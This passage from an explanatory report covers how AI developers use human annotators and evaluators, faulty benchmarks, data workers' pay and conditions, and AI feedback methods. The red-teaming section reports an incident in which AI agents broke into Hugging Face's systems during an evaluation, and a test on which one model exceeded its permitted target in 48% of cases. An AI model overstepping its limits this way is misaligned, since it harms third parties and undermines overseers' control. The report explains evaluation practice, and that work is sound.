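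*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, workers apply the guidelines regardless of their own views, so disagreement suggests a mistake or an unclear rule. In descriptive annotation, workers give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. A developer should decide which it wants before hiring anyone, because the two need different instructions and checks.

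Annotators often disagree even when the work is prescriptive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce details from a 2023 project in which trained annotators applied extensive guidelines to 15,000 online comments. All three annotators agreed on whether a comment was an attack in only 49.4% of cases, and the chance-corrected agreement score was 0.314. Some of the disagreement was surely error, but some comments may have been ambiguous under any rules.

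A developer can partly tell mistakes from meaningful disagreement by giving annotators some of the same items again a few weeks later. If an annotator changes her answer, the first one was probably a slip or a close call. If she gives the same answer, and others who share her background or expertise do too, the disagreement is probably meaningful. Repeating items adds expense, but keeping every annotator's vote alongside the final label adds almost none. Few researchers seem to do even that, since only 14 of the 2,667 tasks in *Who Annotates in NLP?* kept disagreement as a distribution of labels.

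How the model should use the votes that are kept depends on the subject. If three annotators in ten find a reply to the worried parent too blunt, the developer has learned something about how parents may react. But if three in ten think two hours is a safe gap between doses, the developer should correct the label and retrain the annotators.

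## How do people test the finished model?

Good data doesn't guarantee a good model. Training can turn raters' slight preference into a firm habit, and a model can exploit a rubric that every reviewer approved. Developers therefore have people test the model itself, in several ways:

| Test | What it measures | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side ratings | How often raters prefer the new model's answers to the old one's | Release, or more training on subjects where the new model loses |
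| Expert grading | How the model's work compares with a professional's, and why it falls short | Release for that kind of work, new instructions or retraining |
| Red teaming | Which failures a determined tester can cause | A new safeguard, retraining or a delay |
| Trials with some users | Whether the model helps with real work | A wider release, changes or withdrawal |
| Public votes | Which answers visitors to a website prefer | A choice between versions of a model |
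| Ratings of live answers | Whether the product still answers well after launch | A fix, or a return to the previous version |

### Is the new model better than the old one?

In a side-by-side test, both models answer the same prompts, and raters choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote which. If raters prefer the new model in a share p of n comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error is

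$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the new model wins 54% of 400 comparisons with the old one, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the new model may be no better. With 2,500 comparisons, the margin falls to about 2 points, and a 54% win rate is good evidence of an improvement.

But 54% is an average, and the new model could win on emails and recipes while losing on children's medicine. A developer therefore needs enough comparisons in each subject it cares about. If the raters who produced the training data also do the testing, the test may mostly measure how well the model has learned their preferences.

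Developers don't always publish figures from their human tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that testers found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers significantly more accurate and useful than GPT-5.4 Pro's, but gives no win rate for those judgments.

### How do experts grade professional work?

HealthBench grades answers against physicians' rubrics. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals instead compare a model's work directly with a person's. OpenAI built the test from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including social work and film editing.

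People in those occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own past work. They had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. At least three reviewers read each task, and one of them checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided. Half of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public take a professional five hours or more.

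For those 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year's full-time work for one person. The graders could sometimes guess who had done the work, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

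To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders' scores, $H_1$ and $H_2$, is then

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[1-|H_1-H_2|\big]$$

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so a single verdict isn't very reliable, though an average over 1,980 verdicts is much steadier. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is 16 points above chance, compared with 21 for the experts, so the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower, though Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as only 5% below the human figure. The grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers cite evidence that models often favour their own answers.

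In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Counting ties as successes slightly inflates a model's score. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, the model would score 55%.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement doesn't say whether people or the automatic grader made those comparisons, so the 84.9% is hard to compare with the 2025 figures.

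By July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a variant called GDPval-AA instead, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the variant uses the 220 public tasks, and that a panel of judges compares work in pairs to produce a rating for each model. These ratings rank models against each other but don't measure how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

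A win rate also doesn't show how serious each loss was. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about 26% as bad. In another 23%, they thought the model's work had been better after all. In most of the rest, the model's work was usable but weaker than the professional's. For a release decision, the share of catastrophic losses may matter more than the overall win rate.

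The graders' comments can be as useful as their votes. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers prompted it to look at its finished pages before submitting them. That raised its win rate by 5 points without retraining.

GDPval's requests are unusually complete, so models probably do better on them than they would in an office. When the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

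### What does red teaming add?

Red teamers deliberately look for rare faults, which tests on ordinary requests can easily miss. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example. At a million conversations a day, the model would still give that advice about 100 times.

Developers test finished models with their own staff and outside specialists. OpenAI used both for GPT-5.5, with extra testing of the model's knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. For GPT-5.6, it worked with expert organisations and trusted partners, and it also runs bounty programmes for people who report faults. The choice of testers affects which faults they find. A biologist can judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, while a nurse is more likely to notice a wrong dose in a reassuring answer.

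A finding is most useful if somebody else can reproduce it, so testers need to record the whole conversation, the model version, the rule the reply broke and how serious the result could be. Repeating the conversation several times also helps, because a model may give a bad reply once and a good one the next time.

A finding can lead to new demonstrations and also become a test that the developer runs on every later version. The developer should keep training and test examples separate; otherwise, the model may pass because it has learned those particular conversations.

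Developers can also turn a failure from outside the red-teaming programme into a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't rule out failures. For example, after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

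The right response to a failure depends on whether a safeguard would have stopped it. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6's standard safety tests without the product's outer safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. If a model fails such a test but a filter reliably blocks the bad reply, the developer may release the model with the filter. If the filter misses the reply, the developer has reason to improve the filter, retrain the model or delay the launch.

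Red teaming gives a poor estimate of how common a fault is, because testers look for the worst replies. Fifty recorded failures could mean that the model is dangerous or that the testers are very good at finding failures.

### What do real users and live ratings reveal?

Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which it used to strengthen the safeguards before the wider launch.

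Trials like these can measure whether people finish their work. Lovable, which makes an app-building product, reported that GPT-5.6 needed roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model and reduced stuck runs by 15%. Other feedback doesn't tell a developer what to fix, such as an NVIDIA engineer's comment that losing access to GPT-5.5 felt like having a limb amputated. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so neither comment shows what a typical tester thought.

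Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, a software company with a contract is unlikely to ask about a child's fever. Users can like a bad model too, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw.

After launch, some companies pay contractors to judge their products' answers. The contractors can check answers given to users who never click a rating button, and can catch mistakes that a user would have approved because the answer was well written. If they start giving lower ratings, the developer may fix the product or bring back an earlier version.

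But contractors, who in the United States include search quality raters for Google, need enough time and training to check facts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. The survey also covers other kinds of data work, so these figures may not apply to live ratings. If they do, hurried raters probably judge by tone and length, and the product's ratings could stay steady while its factual errors increase.

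### What do public votes measure?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, type a prompt, get two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead should win 51.6%.

The votes measure what visitors like on subjects they choose. New prompts arrive every day, so there is no fixed list of questions for a developer to train a model on. But visitors can vote without checking anything. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If those votes were a fair sample with no ties, visitors agreed with Surge no more often than a coin toss would. Surge sells expert data and has a reason to criticise free votes, so independent graders should repeat the exercise before anyone relies on the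 figure.

A larger dispute is about how developers use the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

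Choosing the highest score favours lucky versions. Suppose a developer submits 50 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. Chance alone would give each score a typical error of about 6 points, so the highest of the 50 would be about 14 points too high on average. In its undated reply, Arena estimates about 11 points for the same case. It objects that the paper's simulation, which suggested gains of over 100 points, used an arbitrary spread of scores. It also argues that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

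Arena is probably right about luck, but new votes can't correct for a version that a developer has tuned to please voters, because new voters may like the same things. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users. Votes for that version couldn't show how good the public one was, however many people voted.

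The two sides also disagree about who benefits from the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, which the companies could use to train models that do well on the site. Arena replies that open models took part in 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that publish only their weights (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%.

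Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training models with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena points out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts, and a model judges the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps with similar prompts, but weaker evidence that it helps win visitors' votes.

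Arena lets any developer test several versions, subject to capacity, and promised to state this policy more clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, which should remove most of the effect of luck. The researchers' first recommendation was to publish the scores of every private version, but Arena didn't promise to do this.

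### What if the test itself is wrong?

Many tests don't need human raters because a program marks the answers. People still write the questions and the marking rules, and their mistakes can go uncorrected for years.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could fix software. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its repair. To build the test, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older collection. Three people reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500.

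OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a good repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description.

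The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection, because models kept failing these 138 problems, which made them unusually likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If a correct repair would fail on those 82 problems, that left little room for honest progress.

A model could still pass some of them if it had seen the original repair in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, each could recall parts of some problems or their solutions. Suppose a share f of the problems is faulty, a model solves a share a of the sound ones, and it passes a share m of the faulty ones from memory. Its score is

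$$S=(1-f)\,a+f\,m$$

If 16% of the test's problems are faulty, a model that solves 90% of the sound problems but has memorized no answers, and so fails all the faulty ones, scores 75.6%. A weaker model that solves 85% of the sound problems but passes half of the faulty ones scores 79.4%, so a developer that relied on this test would release the worse model.

Faults in a test can also make every model look weaker than it is. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems written by expert mathematicians, who also reviewed each other's work. Epoch AI, which runs it, originally had reviewers recheck a random sample and estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed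 errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the collection.

OpenAI reported a score of 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on the easier three tiers in April, and 85.3% for the same model on the corrected version in July. Other conditions may have changed between the two tests, but bad answer keys would produce a gap of about this size. If the model solved 85.3% of the problems but got no credit on the faulty 42%, it would have scored about 49%.

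Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the rankings stayed broadly similar. A developer using the old version would therefore usually have chosen correctly between two models, but would have badly misjudged how close models were to solving such problems. Scoring errors also matter for safety, because OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its framework for severe risks, and a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

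Both collections had passed expert review, so more review of the same kind may not help much. A reviewer who reads a problem can miss an unstated requirement that becomes obvious when a correct solution fails. Problems that strong models repeatedly fail are therefore worth checking for mistakes. But checking only failures can't reveal tests that accept bad work, so somebody also has to examine a sample of the passes.

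The replacement for a faulty test can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

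## Who does the work, and do their conditions affect the data?

Counts of data workers are rough, partly because a platform may count everyone who has ever signed up. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* repeats a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million workers, which covers all online gig work, not just data work. Other figures cover only particular platforms. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) cites an estimate that about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with sites such as Spare5 and Hive Micro by mid-2018, making up 75% of those sites' workforces. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that hires professionals, says it pays 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

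Most annotators live in countries with low wages. Antonio Casilli found that they are generally 18 to 30 years old and earn little for their level of education (AFP, 2025). In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) set out to study data work across Latin America, but most of the workers he met were in Venezuela. He interviewed 38 data workers.

Posada described one of them, Rogelio, in a November 2026 essay for Rest of World, which the Argentine news site Infobae summarises. Rogelio taught computing until the economic crisis and the pandemic left his family without an income. His 13-year-old son discovered that they could label pictures of cars and streets, and made 18 cents in a few hours. In December 2020, they earned $20 in a day from a task marking objects in people's homes. That task disappeared early the next year, and their income fell below the $5 a week that Hive required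 for a payout.

In the United States, contractors rate search results and chatbot answers for products such as Google's. Vendors also hire professionals by the hour. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who writes tasks for Mercor in the evenings. In one task, the model has to write the developmental history of a fictional pupil who needs a special education plan.

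### What the work pays

Scale AI advertises work through its subsidiary Outlier. AFP and Infobae report some of its rates, and *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, gives a typical figure for its rival Surge AI. The $15 figure comes from a survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

| Work | Pay per hour | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors judging answers for Outlier | Up to $180 | Vendor's advertisement |
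| Biology, Malay, or coding in Spanish for Outlier | $30 to $50 | Vendor's advertisement |
| Surge's annotators | About $30 | Press report |
| US data workers in the survey | $15 (median) | Workers' own reports |
| Swahili in Tanzania for Outlier | Up to $12.50 | Vendor's advertisement |
| Tagalog in the Philippines for Outlier | Up to $7.50 | Vendor's advertisement |

Workers can earn well below the advertised maximums because much of their time is unpaid. In the US survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, so adding eight unpaid hours would reduce $15 an hour to less than $12. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, but waiting is a common theme in workers' accounts. Training can be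 unpaid too. circe's friend, the maths student who corrected a model's working for Outlier, did two hours of unpaid onboarding before his first project.

### The market for data

*Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate, from investors and industry insiders, that AI developers spent more than $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), relying on a TIME article, puts spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading developer. At that rate, five companies would account for only about half of the larger estimate, so neither number should be taken as precise.

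Vendors' revenues have grown quickly. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale $870 million. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that Mercor's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Mercor says it pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, which would be nearly three-quarters of that revenue. This share is approximate because the two figures come from different months.

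This business is also unstable, since a few customers buy most of the data. Appen, an older Australian vendor, got 80% of its revenue from five clients, and its market value fell from over $4.3 billion in 2020 to under $130 million in 2025. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Meta's rivals took work elsewhere, and demand at one of Scale's competitors tripled. The risk of losing a big customer overnight gives vendors a strong reason to hire people they can drop quickly, which probably explains many of the sudden endings that workers describe.

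### What workers aren't told

A developer often gives the work to a vendor, which may pass it to another company before it reaches a worker. The worker may see only a platform and a project codename. A friend of circe's, for example, had projects called "Green Eggs and Ham" and "Cabbage Patch".

According to Longreads, Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge about Mercor and similar companies. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and if workers learned its name, their contracts forbade them to tell even their colleagues. One man spent his days marking exactly when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. Nobody had told him what the work was for, but he guessed that he was helping a chatbot hold a natural conversation.

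Workers also can't know who will use their data later, because vendors can sell some of it to several customers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. Forbes got that figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk was more specific, reporting data that indicated Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. An opinion piece in Lawfare argues that the US should restrict such sales. An American programmer who agreed would have trouble acting on that view, because she wouldn't know which projects to refuse.

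### Contracts, monitoring and lawsuits

Platforms generally treat data workers as independent contractors, who usually have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Outlier's terms let it delay payment during an investigation and close an account immediately, for any reason. According to Infobae, Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale's platform for cheaper labelling. He argues that a professional qualification raises the advertised rate but leaves the platform in control of pay and conditions. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the same spread of gig-style terms to doctors and lawyers.

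Projects can end with little or no warning. A screenwriter featured by Longreads (2026) was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, Scale cited stronger security protocols and said it had given three weeks' notice. It later admitted that Kenyan workers never got the notices, which it blamed on operational errors.

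Some work is also offered again at lower pay. A designer who tagged videos for Meta through Mercor earned $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same job reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

Two American lawsuits could affect these terms:

- **Scale AI.** In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, in San Francisco, workers claim unpaid wages and expenses. Scale and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million, while denying that they broke the law and maintaining that the workers were contractors. Up to about $4.2 million of that would go to lawyers. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November.
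- **Mercor.** *White v. Mercor*, in Texas, accuses the company of wrongly classifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. The complaint alleges that Mercor sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens with a program called Insightful and deducts hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to pursue a separate case. The court ruled on that request and a motion to dismiss on 12 November, but the text was still unpublished four days later.

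The Scale settlement would compensate workers but leave open whether they were employees, so other vendors could continue much as before. The Mercor case might resolve that question if it stays in court.

Companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to count hours accurately and stop workers from using AI. But the records it creates can be leaked. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several more lawsuits in April 2026, after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

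Many people still want these jobs. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of training AI as from 40 hours of helping real families. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers value flexible work they can do from home or fit around other needs. Even "Victoria", a communications expert who told Bianet about a chaotic project, remembered that she liked watching her wages add up on the screen. Some workers also seem willing to accept lower pay for stability. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex was paid less than Mercor's rates but had two years of steady work with good team leaders, until all 30 people on his team learned by email that the project was over.

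### Do bad conditions make bad data?

It seems obvious that hurried, anxious people would produce worse data. The evidence is uneven, though, and much of it is testimony.

Cutting the paid time for a task can affect both workers' pay and the data they produce. A retail expert on one of Mercor's projects told Dzieza that her limit had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. If a task paid $50 an hour and still took eight hours to do properly, that cut would reduce the worker's pay to about $22 an hour. She could rush, work partly for free or get a chatbot to help. The retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail at, so she asked chatbots to suggest some and then asked another to make the result sound human. Another worker turned off the time tracker and finished his tasks unpaid, so his data may have been fine. A developer that looked only at the finished work might never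 notice the problem.

The US workers who complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity about short time limits are well placed to judge how those limits affect their work, but the survey didn't count their mistakes. In a study of persuasive answers, Wen and colleagues counted the mistakes of rushed evaluators. But everyone doing the same task had the same time limit, so the results can't show how many errors more time would have prevented.

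In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, fewer crowd workers used chatbots when the task discouraged it, which is firmer evidence that working rules can change data. The researchers changed the rules about tools, not the pay or the deadline, so the retail expert's explanation remains untested.

The strongest evidence that working conditions affect the data concerns instructions. Sap and colleagues found that different instructions changed how people labelled tweets, and Tsipras and colleagues found the same for photos. These experiments compared fixed sets of instructions, but many data workers complain that their instructions keep changing. Victoria said that her project's rubrics changed constantly and that team leaders rarely answered questions, with some posting "No DMs!" on their profiles.

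Changing a labelling rule can improve the data, but only if someone deals with the labels made under the old rule. Suppose the guidelines first reserve "emergency" for children who are unconscious, then extend it to any child who is hard to wake. If half of the labels on messages about hard-to-wake children predate the change and nobody corrects them, a model trained on all of them will learn that a child who is hard to wake is an emergency about half the time, even if every annotator followed the guidelines perfectly.

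High staff turnover could lower data quality in some ways and raise it in others. New workers haven't learned how earlier disputes were settled, and when pay falls from $21 to $16, those with better options will probably leave first. Victoria's project tripled its workforce while her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, so experienced people were getting less work. But Geva and colleagues found that models can pick up the habits of a few prolific annotators, which is less likely when many people share the work. Nobody in these accounts compared the quality of the data before and after the staff changed.

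Fear of rejection might be harder to detect. Workers on Victoria's project worried that one badly rated task could end their contract. If a paediatrician thinks a rubric's dosing rule is wrong but expects the reviewer to mark her down for saying so, she has good reason to follow it. If workers did this, agreement between them would rise even as the data got worse. This is plausible, but the testimony shows only that people were afraid, not that they changed their answers.

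There is less evidence than one might expect for the common claim that low pay produces bad data. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, told The Verge that the data he had received in earlier jobs was full of mistakes by people who earned very little and lacked relevant backgrounds. He may be right, but he sells a more expensive alternative, and his account doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of expertise. ImageNet is a partial counterexample, because its workers earned pennies for each task and most of its labels were still right. But several people voted on each photo, and most of them could recognise common subjects such as dogs. Neither is true when one tax lawyer writes a rubric that nobody else on the project is qualified to question.

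Vendors could learn much more about how working conditions affect the data, and do so quite cheaply. A vendor could randomly assign workers different time limits or pay rates for the same tasks, then have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them. It should also record unpaid hours, because a short time limit might otherwise look harmless when workers were finishing the tasks in unpaid time.

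Expert tasks and answer keys would be a good place to start, because mistakes in them seem to do more harm than mistakes in preference ratings. If a pharmacist runs out of paid time before checking the last two prescriptions, the model may learn from her mistake over thousands of attempts.

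## How much of this work can models do themselves?

A model never runs out of paid time, and it can compare two answers for a small fraction of what a person costs. Developers therefore give models a large part of the work that people used to do, though how much depends on the task:

| Task | What models now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Label most items once people have settled the categories | Define the categories, label the examples that guide the model, decide hard cases |
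| Writing answers | Write most demonstrations | Write prompts, and solve problems that models can't |
| Comparing answers | Make many of the comparisons, and in some projects all of them | Compare answers for developers who can afford it, especially on specialist subjects |
| Grading | Apply rubrics to far more answers than people could read | Write rubrics and check whether the grader applies them correctly |
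| Checking | Flag suspicious items and try to cheat on tasks | Rule on flagged items and decide which answers count as correct |

### Labels and written answers

A large number of cheap labels can make up for some labelling mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on a GPT model's labels did as well as those trained on people's, or slightly better. With 24,774 GPT labels, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions by 0.024 to 0.045 on macro F1, but the fourth still did better with human labels. The larger set cost about a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels. A Qwen model's labels were slightly worse than people's at equal volume.

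Models have taken over more of the work in writing demonstrations than in any other task. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that strong models now produce better answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to GPT-4, because earlier models such as Llama 2 weren't reliable enough. Datasets have since grown too large for people to write. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, has about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion. At a thousand words an hour, people would need roughly 7 million hours to write the larger dataset.

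Critics worry about model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare facts and styles, and small mistakes build up. Lambert thinks this is mostly a danger when developers train on unfiltered text from a single model. Developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human writing, using several models and filtering the results.

Models can also write the prompts. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset for which people supplied little more than a list of 724 university subjects from China's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. A model generated types of question for each subject and turned them into prompts. 65 models answered each prompt, a program sorted the answers into five clusters and kept one from each, and GPT-4 scored the five in pairs. Models trained on this dataset did better than ones trained on a public dataset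 180 times as large.

The prompt writers made some mistakes, such as asking for a summary of an article without including it, so the researchers had a model look for incomplete or impossible prompts and rewrite them. The list of subjects also limits what the data covers. A university catalogue will include paediatrics, but nothing in it would lead a model to write "gave calpol at 1 still 39 what do i do".

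### How Constitutional AI works

Replacing people is more contentious when the task is to judge what counts as harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harm:

1. People write principles. The researchers wrote 16 for criticising answers and 16 for comparing them, along with some worked examples.
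2. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. For example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
3. A program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrites its answer, this time advising against the idea. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has four revisions.
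5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers, through supervised fine-tuning.
6. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model reads them with a randomly chosen principle, such as one favouring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gives each reply a probability of being the better one.
7. These probabilities help train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF.

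A probability can carry more information than a rater's click. If the comparing model gives reply A a probability t of being better, the reward model's loss is

$$L=-t\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-t)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=t$. A probability of 0.6 leads to a score difference of about 0.4, and 0.99 leads to one of 4.6. When the researchers had the comparing model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme replies. They fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so no comparison could call for a difference of more than about 0.4.

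Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it almost never dodged a question. However, this wasn't a fair comparison of human and AI judgment. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only to choose the less harmful reply, which probably trained the older model to say things like "I can't answer that". In the new tests, it told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections. The older model's lower score may therefore be due to the outdated guidelines as much as to the judgment of the workers who followed them.

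With too much training, the new assistant became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusations and overreactions seemed to help and needed no new human comparisons.

### Who has influence when a model does the judging?

*Constitutional AI* still relied on a lot of human work. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 model comparisons about harm. But on harm, influence moved from the raters to whoever wrote the principles. Each of the 16 principles for comparing replies applied to about 11,400 comparisons on average. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc, for research, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders revise them.

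A list of 16 principles is much easier to dispute than a set of 100,000 ratings, because people can read the whole list and object to a particular principle. But the principles don't define words like "ethical" and "polite". The model making the comparisons learned what those words mean mostly from its pretraining text, so the people who wrote that text also influence how it applies the principles.

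Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents of this kind. Manning's book chapter *Alignment through principles* covers Anthropic's list of principles and OpenAI's Model Spec. It also covers teaching the document to a model during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The document then serves as training material as well as a standard for judging the model's answers. Outsiders can use the published documents to compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated aims, but they can't tell from the text how much weight each part had in training.

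### Does AI feedback work as well as human feedback?

*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once, so it couldn't show what happens when a model simply takes over the raters' job. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google. They trained copies of a small model with reinforcement learning, using comparisons made either by people or by a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then judged the results:

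| | Trained on AI comparisons | Trained on human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

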